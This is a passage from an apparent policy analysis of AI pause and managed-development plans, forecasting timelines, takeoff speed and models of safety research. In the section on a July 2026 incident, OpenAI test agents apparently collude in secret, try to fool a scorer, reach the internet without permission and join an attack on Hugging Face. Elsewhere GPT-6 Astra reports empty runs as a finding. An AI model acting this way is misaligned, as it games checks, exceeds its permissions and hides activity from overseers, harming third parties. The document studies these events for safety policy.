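Chips and algorithms would meanwhile keep improving. As under the MIRI draft, a university's computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors would have to police ordinary computing. One reader doubted that this would take decades, because someone might discover a learning method that needs only modest hardware. The reader wanted the plan to forbid researchers to share ideas. The reply was that the plan already slows work on algorithms, but it doesn't include such a ban.

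Alexander adds a consideration that the main text leaves out, the ongoing risk (or "state hazard") from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this risk to argue for speed, but Alexander thinks it allows decades of delay because he expects AI to be the greater danger for now.

### An economy that doubles every year

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. An AI that can do everything an expert does is in effect an extra worker, and the number of such workers grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Kokotajlo estimates that it would double once or twice a year. Suppose AI workers start out producing a hundredth as much as human workers, and their output doubles twice a year. They would produce as much as human workers in a little over three years, and after that the whole economy would grow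 nearly as fast as AI output.

In the scenario, growth reaches about 85 percent a year in 2032–33. Governments then use tradable permits for compute and robots to limit it to roughly one doubling a year, because they fear that faster growth would be destabilising. Uneven growth would be dangerous too. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and an equally large Chinese one by 100 percent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Even with this limit, world output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year.

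The permits fund a citizen's dividend, which people need because only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Alexander reports that the dividend rises with compute production, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

The dividend figures are hard to reconcile with the limit on growth. They imply a 64-fold rise in two years, but an economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold in that time. Paying $1.6 million to every American would take about 18 times the country's 2025 output. The result depends heavily on how one adjusts for prices when AI makes most goods very cheap, and on how much of the new output the government can collect.

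Several readers questioned the assumptions behind this growth. Investors must keep paying for data centres until the returns arrive, and electricity, memory chips and factory equipment must stay in sufficient supply for years. Robots must also learn to build power stations, mines and chip factories with little help. One author replied that shortages already slow construction, but not enough to rule out such growth, and that companies close to automating AI research are probably close to capable robots as well. A reader with years of factory experience was unconvinced, arguing that even folding sheet metal is very hard to teach a machine, and that permits and raw materials take time whether people or robots do the work.

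Most economists don't expect anything like Plan A's boom. The project says the mainstream view is that growth will continue at about 3 percent a year, and that its own disagreement with this view explains why so little economic research takes such AI seriously. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The study ends before Plan A's boom begins, so it can't refute the plan, but it shows how widely serious opinion varies.

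Slower growth would do little harm to alignment research but more to political support for the plan, because the dividend is the main reason for voters to accept losing their jobs. Alexander admits that the plan requires unusually good government. The authors hope AI advisers will make this possible by forecasting the effects of policies well enough for voters to trust them. But voters would then be trusting AIs that nobody had yet proved to be aligned.

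### Plan S, the longer shutdown

In the authors' version of Plan S, people keep using existing models and companies keep building data centres to run them, but nobody creates new models. Kokotajlo thinks even this would transform the world about as much as the internet did, over twenty years. The authors treat Plan S as a serious alternative and told one reader that it "might even be better than Plan A". Their main objection is that the shutdown would probably collapse eventually. If nobody had used the time well, the race would resume where it stopped.

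The choice depends largely on how hard alignment is, as a simplified calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose each year of waiting adds 0.01 to the total hazard from all causes, including failed agreements and secret projects. Suppose also that the final step to superintelligence has a hazard that research halves at regular intervals. In the easier case, this hazard starts at 0.5 and halves every five years. In the harder case, it starts at 1.5 and halves every twenty.

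| Probability of catastrophe | No wait | 14-year wait | 48-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier alignment | 39% | 19% | 38% |
| Harder alignment | 78% | 65% | 53% |

The best wait is about 14 years in the easier case and about 48 years in the harder one. Someone who believes in the easier case would want something like Plan A and would see Plan S as wasting AI's benefits, while someone who believes in the harder case would think Plan A stops much too soon. They could disagree this way even if they agreed completely about how quickly treaties decay.

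Some readers argued that a shutdown could last if governments also destroyed the advanced chip factories and their equipment. One reader estimated that rebuilding them would take ten to twenty years, which would leave time to revive a broken agreement. This reader also expected the world to improve during a long halt, as Europe has since 1926, so that friendlier governments would eventually restart the work.

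The same reader thought that officials would be far better at controlling factories than algorithms. Suppose an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the regulator understands the method, companies in Europe and America have copied it, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a small change in a safety score. The reader doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half. This is a serious criticism of Plan A, because Dean concedes that regulators would have to carry most of the burden.

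One of the authors replied that destroying the factories might be at least as good as Plan A, but would make secret projects more dangerous, because 100,000 hidden chips would give a government little advantage in a world full of AI but might give it a large one in a world that had given up advanced computing. The reader answered that hidden chips would wear out in about five years, and that a secret superintelligence would find no robot factories or drone armies to take over, whereas Plan A would have built plenty of both.

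Another reader pointed out that the paper's version of Plan S also has the dry-tinder problem. If chip research continues during a decades-long shutdown, any later race will be much faster. A version that also held back chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would avoid this.

Supporters of a long halt also want time to make people more intelligent, for example by choosing or editing the genes of embryos, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo thinks raising the intelligence of a whole population would take at least forty years, and notes that many of the cleverest people today are racing to build superintelligence.

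### Who would sign, and who would own the companies

The plan requires leaders who already believe that superintelligence is near and that the race with China makes it more dangerous. A commenter on the project's announcement argued that politicians don't think this way, and that a typical presidential candidate sees AI and China as separate subjects and finds superintelligence absurd. One of the project's researchers partly agreed, writing in a reply to readers of *Additional research for Plan A* that the plan probably won't happen unless Washington decides to change course. The researcher would pitch it to the Trump administration and any later one, and expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives.

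Leaders who accepted the premises might still reject the terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the deal is made attractive to China by giving it American research, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Kokotajlo's best answer is that Americans have their own reasons to want limits. He says a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons, and that the machines might also escape everyone's control. This would persuade a president worried about losing control, but perhaps not one who wanted that power.

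Readers noted that the authors ask whether a deal is good for China, but Xi Jinping and his circle make the decision, and a deal that made ordinary citizens rich and independent might weaken these leaders. An author replied that the leaders would be in far greater danger if they lost the race to the United States, and that they are likely to lose it because they have much less compute.

Private companies keep training and selling models throughout Plan A. The reader who doubted that politicians would accept its premises also doubted that this could last. A government that believed superintelligence was as dangerous as Plan A assumes would hardly leave it in private hands, and a government that didn't would have no reason to make a deal. The Defense Production Act gives American presidents powers to direct industry, and a candidate who promised to take over unpopular AI companies could win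 more support than any rival with a subtler policy.

The plan's answer has to be that state ownership would defeat one of its purposes. It calls for many competing companies because a single AI project would give enormous power to whoever ran it, whether a president or a chief executive. This is a good reason to keep ownership spread out, but it doesn't explain what would stop a frightened government from taking over. The project lists domestic governance among the least certain parts of the plan.

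### When the deal would have to start, and from what balance of power

The deal may come too late, even by the authors' own estimates. In their story, the president makes it in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, and he accepts that events will probably move a bit faster than the story. Under the plan, the deal begins a year before AI can automate programming. If it began after AI had automated programming, a secret project would start with much stronger models, and could become dangerous sooner than the decade or more that the plan assumes.

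If progress stalls instead, the restrictions could do more harm than good. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and another objected that slowing it down would then make the world worse for no reason. Alexander thinks that if AI is going to produce only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. But it would still matter to companies, which would have to publish their research and accept inspectors. The central ban, on an explosion of AI research, would do little harm if such an explosion can't happen. Kokotajlo also points out that people have predicted for years that AI progress was about to stall, and that nearly all the specific obstacles they named have been overcome.

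The plan assumes that China is far enough behind to welcome a tie and that the United States fears its own systems more than it values its lead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since slower American research would also slow the Chinese companies that copy it. The United States could then act before settling everything with China. This approach would work less well if Chinese companies learned to make progress without copying American research.

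## How soon and how fast

Forecasts about AI cover two questions that people often conflate: when AI will take over its own research, and how quickly it will improve after that. The first answer doesn't determine the second. A laboratory might hand its research to AI in 2028 and still need ten years to reach superintelligence, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. Or the handover might come in 2045 and superintelligence might follow six months later. Governments can use the years before the handover to prepare, but afterwards they can mostly only react, and the time they have to do so depends on how fast AI improves.

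### Forecasts of different milestones

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. Its first forecast was for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters relied on METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. They extended the trend to the length they thought an automated coder would need.

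Kokotajlo had just cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because a new model impressed him. He also thought that AI's time horizon was doubling every four months. A threefold increase takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a steady trend this one judgement brought his forecast forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, if any does. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. A team working 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI would then reach 2 times, then 3, then 5.

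By November the project was forecasting a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, defined as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so its next estimate could easily move the forecast back to a later date.

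Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed meaning. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects one within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks his company's GPT-6 Astra is already AGI, according to Latent Space.

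The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) about a much broader milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as AI outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | April 2026 |
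| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project) | November 2026 |
| Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 (Legg) | November 2026 |
| AGI with the full range of human abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 (Hassabis) | October 2026 |
| AI that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047 (median superforecaster), 2050 (median expert) | April–May 2026 |

The institute's dates assume that the milestone comes this century, so anyone who doubts that would give a later date. They also predate most of this year's mathematical breakthroughs. "Every occupation" is a demanding standard too, since one profession that is hard to automate is enough to delay the milestone. But differences in definition can't explain a gap of twenty years. If AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, it will presumably be set to work on the remaining professions, and the milestone would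 take until 2050 only if progress after that were slow. Much of the disagreement about dates is therefore about how fast AI would progress once it takes over AI research.

### From automated research to superintelligence

The usual figure for the takeoff period, 18 months, is tentative. The AI Futures Project used it as an example in its paper on pacing and said it was highly uncertain about the speed. Still, the figure is consistent with the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, once the scenario is adjusted for actual progress. In the scenario, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which would stretch that year to about 18 months. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to 75 percent, which would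 make it 16 months.

These figures assume that automated research keeps speeding itself up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when that would happen. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues even when the company adds no more people or chips. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee this, because good ideas get harder to find, and AI might use them up faster than it gets better at finding new ones.

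They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9 percent per point, though it seems to be rising.

A loop at 9/15, or 60 percent, of the required strength still speeds up research. If returns stay constant, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original. Research would settle at 2.5 times the pace that people and chips alone would produce. At 90 percent of the required strength it would settle at ten times that pace, and at 100 percent it would never settle. So METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is good evidence that the loop exists, but it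 doesn't show that the loop will run away.

### How good a researcher AI already is

Much of the 9 percent estimate comes from AI's help to engineers. The estimate leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that skill by giving 20 models eight research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model being tested chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate AI wrote the code every time. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked on the problems under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

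Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match the experts' results with less than half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled every three months.

The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be real because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better idea may save many hours of computing while raising the final score only a little.

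Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a component that didn't already exist in the research literature. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not have called for it. In a smaller test on four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, as it usually is in real research, and the models' efficiency fell by about half. That result is a bigger problem for predictions of a fast takeoff.

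The laboratories' own accounts mostly support a fast takeoff. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes an open-ended experiment in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent, with five to seven days each. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But the companies choose which results to publish, and outside measurements were less dramatic. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but as of August, Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, saw no recent speed-up in its data.

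Epoch also tested whether AI could do the work of its staff. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two met 65 percent of Epoch's standards for employees, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little space for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs came back empty, and it then reported the empty runs as a finding about the models.

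Epoch repeated the test on newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on the capabilities index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work. An 82 percent score is still a failure if someone has to find and repair the other 18 percent. But it is a big improvement on October's best score, and Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task because AI could do it.

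TasteVal and Epoch's test don't really conflict, because TasteVal gave models a clear problem and a score to track their progress, while Epoch's test required them to decide what was worth saying. In political science, too, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to pick better questions. A fast takeoff is therefore most plausible if laboratories can turn most of AI research into problems with a score. Much of it already looks like that, since reductions in the cost of training a model are easy to measure.

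### Chips, experiments and uneven progress

Even an excellent AI researcher has to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and other preliminary work, and 10 percent for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Better research taste is the obvious way around a limited supply of chips, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments can do twice as much with the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if their trend held in a fully automated laboratory, the feedback loop would become self-sustaining on most plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about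 30 percent of the budget. When they put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. A 40-hour run on a single chip is far smaller than a frontier training run, and the trend has lasted less than a year, so it may not continue for another two.

AI may also speed up only some of the work. If half the cost of training a model lies in steps that AI can improve, making those steps free would only double the efficiency of the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, a burst of rapid progress that fades as the steps AI can't improve come to account for most of the cost. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at running a hospital or a court. In that case, the effect on the economy might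 be small.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the economy slowly in any case. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" because people controlled them and took decades to absorb them. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. The last stage usually takes longest. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. Large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and trained workers to use them.

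Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same gap between ability and reliability to slow AI agents, as it slowed self-driving cars, and think AI can learn some of what it needs only through careful use in the real world.

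Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people became powerful through tools and institutions more than through better brains, and that an AI gains power only if someone gives it access to money, machines or weapons. They expect companies to extend that access gradually, after a system has worked well in less important roles, and they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They doubt that AI will ever do much better than skilled people at predicting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because events depend partly on chance and people stubbornly resist such persuasion.

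Narayanan and Kapoor's policy follows from the slow pace they expect. If AI spreads over decades, its harms will appear in particular places, and people can respond to them there. They call this approach resilience, and it includes filtering scam emails, patching software, screening orders for dangerous DNA, protecting whistleblowers, and hiring officials who understand the technology. A halt would require governments to control who can build powerful AI, even as the knowledge spreads and the cost falls. It would concentrate AI in a few hands, and if the controls failed, society would have had no practice at defending itself. Racing also makes little sense, because the bottleneck is adoption. A laboratory that gets its model six months earlier gains little if hospitals need twenty years to use it well.

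Some evidence fits this picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents. Programmers in the study produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

The argument that slow adoption gives protection is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company doesn't need a hospital regulator's permission to use its own model, and it can reorganize its work around the model in weeks. July's break-ins happened during internal testing, before customers had access to the agents, so slow adoption didn't prevent them. Resilience helps with scams and software flaws that people can recover from, but it helps less against a system that could prevent recovery.

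Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since narrowed what they mean by calling AI a normal technology. In September 2025 they wrote that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable, and that AI's benefits and harms depend on how people deploy it. Two months later they published a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI matching people at everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon, that nobody should yet let AI control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about how likely such scenarios were. That leaves policymakers with the fairly specific question of whether a laboratory can automate its research before the rest of the world has adapted.

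### Three paths on three timelines

Suppose AI beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks in two, ten or thirty years (late 2028, 2036 or 2056). Each path would then involve different actions and waste different things.

| Path | Two years | Ten years | Thirty years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Halt at once by emergency order. Wastes two years of gains from stronger models, if they would have been safe. | Negotiate, and build the means to halt. Halting today wastes most of a decade of benefits and of research on better models. | Keep the option open. Halting today wastes a generation's benefits. |
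| Acceleration | Race. Wastes the last chance to do safety work first. | Race. Wastes the years in which rivals could have reached an agreement. | Build and deploy under ordinary law. Wastes little, as long as people fix problems as they appear. |
| Managed development | Impose crude rules now. Wastes some months of progress, and any effort spent on rules that start too late. | Test simple rules and tighten them. Wastes some speed and money. | Require reporting and build resilience. Stricter rules waste decades of compliance work. |

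On the two-year timeline, almost nothing that depends on normal politics would be ready in time. California's proposed law would introduce independent checks in October 2028, about when they would stop being useful. The short timeline also weakens the case for acceleration. If growth doubled from 2 to 4 percent a year, after two years people would be only 4 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, which is hardly enough to change how much they spend on safety.

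Ten years would be long enough to negotiate a treaty like START, which took nine, and for governments to learn which rules laboratories can evade. Faster growth would make people about 21 percent richer, which would help modestly. Managed development looks best in this case because its rules would have the time they need to work.

After thirty years the same difference in growth would make people 79 percent richer, and only after that long does the argument that wealth makes people safer have some force. A halt would also have to last until 2056, and with a 3 percent chance of collapse each year, it would have only a 40 percent chance of lasting that long. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is strongest on this timeline, provided that the takeoff is also slow. If a six-month takeoff followed thirty quiet years, a country that had prepared for it would fare better than one that had taken the quiet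 as proof that AI was a normal technology.

Nobody knows which timeline is right, but better measurements could narrow the range. IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated research in advance and moving chips and staff to safer work if a company crosses one. That requires figures only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on the computing used to run AI systems that do research.

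## Does extra time make AI safer

Supporters of a pause and of managed development both assume that people can use extra time to make AI safer. Delay alone only adds state hazard, the risk that builds up the longer the current situation lasts, so researchers have to use the time to learn how to make later models safer. Sceptics doubt that researchers can learn enough from today's models, or that the lessons will still apply to stronger ones. They also expect chips to accumulate during a halt, making progress even faster afterwards.

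### Whether today's models can teach enough

The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicted that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or something weaker. Amodei raised a similar objection at the time. The worry was reasonable, since nobody can study how a model deceives people if the model can't deceive them.

A reader who replied to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* pointed out that hardly anyone has worked on alignment theory, which doesn't need stronger models. The reader added that if researchers found during a pause that they did need stronger models, laboratories could resume and improve them slowly. The second point looks like the better answer, because MIRI has worked on alignment for more than two decades without solving it, which suggests that theory alone is slow.

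The objection would also rule out a pause every year until a model was too dangerous to study, because researchers would probably always learn more from the next model than from the current best one. Anyone who makes this objection needs to say how capable a model has to be. Amodei says today's models are capable enough, calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are a good test of whether he is right.

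### What the July incident taught

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

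The agents seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

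METR had limited access to OpenAI. Its investigators spent six days there and covered one week of the agents' activity. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. Because there was so much material, they used AI agents to analyse most of it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their account is good evidence of what the agents they investigated did, but it provides little evidence of how easily OpenAI could have stopped them.

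OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. During one training run for the model mainly responsible, elaborate cheating became more common, and the training rewarded it. Models that had learned to work in teams began to communicate where they weren't supposed to. They also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

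These findings support Amodei. Nobody could have learned them from GPT-4, and they suggest practical changes, such as giving agents an acceptable way to give up. But some of the evidence points the other way. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, yet the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much of this was happening. OpenAI didn't use the six weeks in between. Cheating for a reward is also an old problem. OpenAI cites a boat-racing program from about ten years ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Ten more years didn't fix the problem, although for most of that time few people were trying to and the models were too weak to do much harm.

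OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It has tightened its safeguards and says it will pace capabilities "when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of them. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down and thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He has good reason not to blame OpenAI alone, because METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

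Accelerationists could count the incident as a success, since it did little damage and engineers found the faults and started fixing them. Amodei fears a more capable swarm with the same faults, but he is assuming that alignment won't improve as fast as capability. A supporter of stopping could reply that nobody should rely on alignment keeping up, because the company that trained these agents took weeks to discover what they were doing.

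### The chips that pile up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. Compute overhang is the same danger as Plan A's "dry tinder". It doesn't require idle chips, because a laboratory that spends a pause serving customers and buying more hardware can switch all of that hardware to training when the pause ends. The 2023 essay on pauses warned that this could bring a sudden jump in capability and concentrate power in one or a few AI systems.

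AI Impacts asks whether a laboratory that resumes work after a pause would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. Gan calculates a result between the two. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause, the laboratory has four times as much compute and works twice as fast. The takeoff period then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays its end by only about five months.

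The pause adds a year with the weakest model, but the laboratory then makes up nearly seven months by moving faster through every later stage. Most of the time saved comes from the early stages, but the upper half of the rise in capability also takes about two months instead of three. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI itself can help with alignment. If so, losing even that one month could matter.

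*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2024 post, answers that it is unusual for a side effect to outweigh the main effect, so critics of pausing need evidence when they claim this. Gan's figures partly support this reply, since the rebound cancels more than half of the delay but not all of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reply in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on their book's website. They say alignment requires serial effort, in which each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers can't fully substitute for more years. They also note that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a fair criticism of Altman, since more hardware makes any overhang worse, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

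The most practical answer is to control the pace of development after a pause. With four times as many chips, a laboratory can follow its old schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If a government held it to that schedule, every milestone would arrive a full year late, and the laboratory could use the overhang of spare chips for safety research. But somebody has to enforce the schedule, and nobody would if the pause ended because an agreement had collapsed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on pauses between countries, Gan finds that two years of compliance would cut a rival's catch-up time from 12 months to under six.

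### Turning research into lower risk

Gan's main paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how much safety research a government would need before it could promise both low risk and a short delay. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute to make models stronger, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of every later model:

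hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Each time S rises by 0.69, the hazard halves. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving H would lower the probability to 50 percent, and halving H again would lower it to 29 percent.

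The formula assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people from future ones, which sceptics have good reason to question. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI put much more compute into monitoring the reasoning that its models write out. But models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which is one reason they are becoming harder to oversee. What researchers learn from monitoring written reasoning may be much less useful once models no longer write it out.

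Gan tests what happens if some of the knowledge fades. In the table, a laboratory pauses for 12 months, moves the compute it was using for stronger models into safety research, and then returns to its old schedule. Without the pause, the risk is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that still applies by then | Risk if the pause starts at once | Best time to start | Risk at the best time |
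| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 31% | Month 2 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 30% | Month 9 | 27% |

Losing half the knowledge doubles the remaining risk, but the pause still prevents more than half of the original risk. Delaying the pause until there are better models to study helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early lessons also fade, and even then by just three percentage points. Delay is also dangerous because, at full speed, three quarters of the risk comes in the last three of the 18 months.

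A gradual fade is a mild assumption, though. MIRI fears that safety methods will seem to work until a system is clever enough to defeat them, then fail all at once. In that case, most of the knowledge would become useless just when people needed it, and the table would be far too optimistic.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Suppose the government promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.049 per month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

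Without any safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings. If the laboratory put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months (the figures are rounded). The government has 30 months, made up of 18 months for full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay.

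That is comfortable only if the research is productive enough. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take about 34 months and the government couldn't keep both promises under any policy. The research has to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and probably more, because the laboratory needs some of its compute to build the final model.

Gan's solution is for the laboratory to put all its compute into safety for a year and make no model stronger. Then it follows its old development schedule with an eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario.

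This leaves customers with no AI services for 30 months. They lose everything they would have had in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value of five years' services. The five-year loss is small because Gan expects AI services to grow so fast that most of their value comes after month 30. If full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 percent. Gan also assumes that the company's compute keeps quadrupling every year, although a company that sold nothing for 30 months would struggle to pay for its chips.

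Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services customers lose under the plan. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory could spend seven and a half months learning and keep serving customers afterwards. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, though they would still lose about half of the first two years' services. The risk would again be 8 percent.

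### Where the numbers come from

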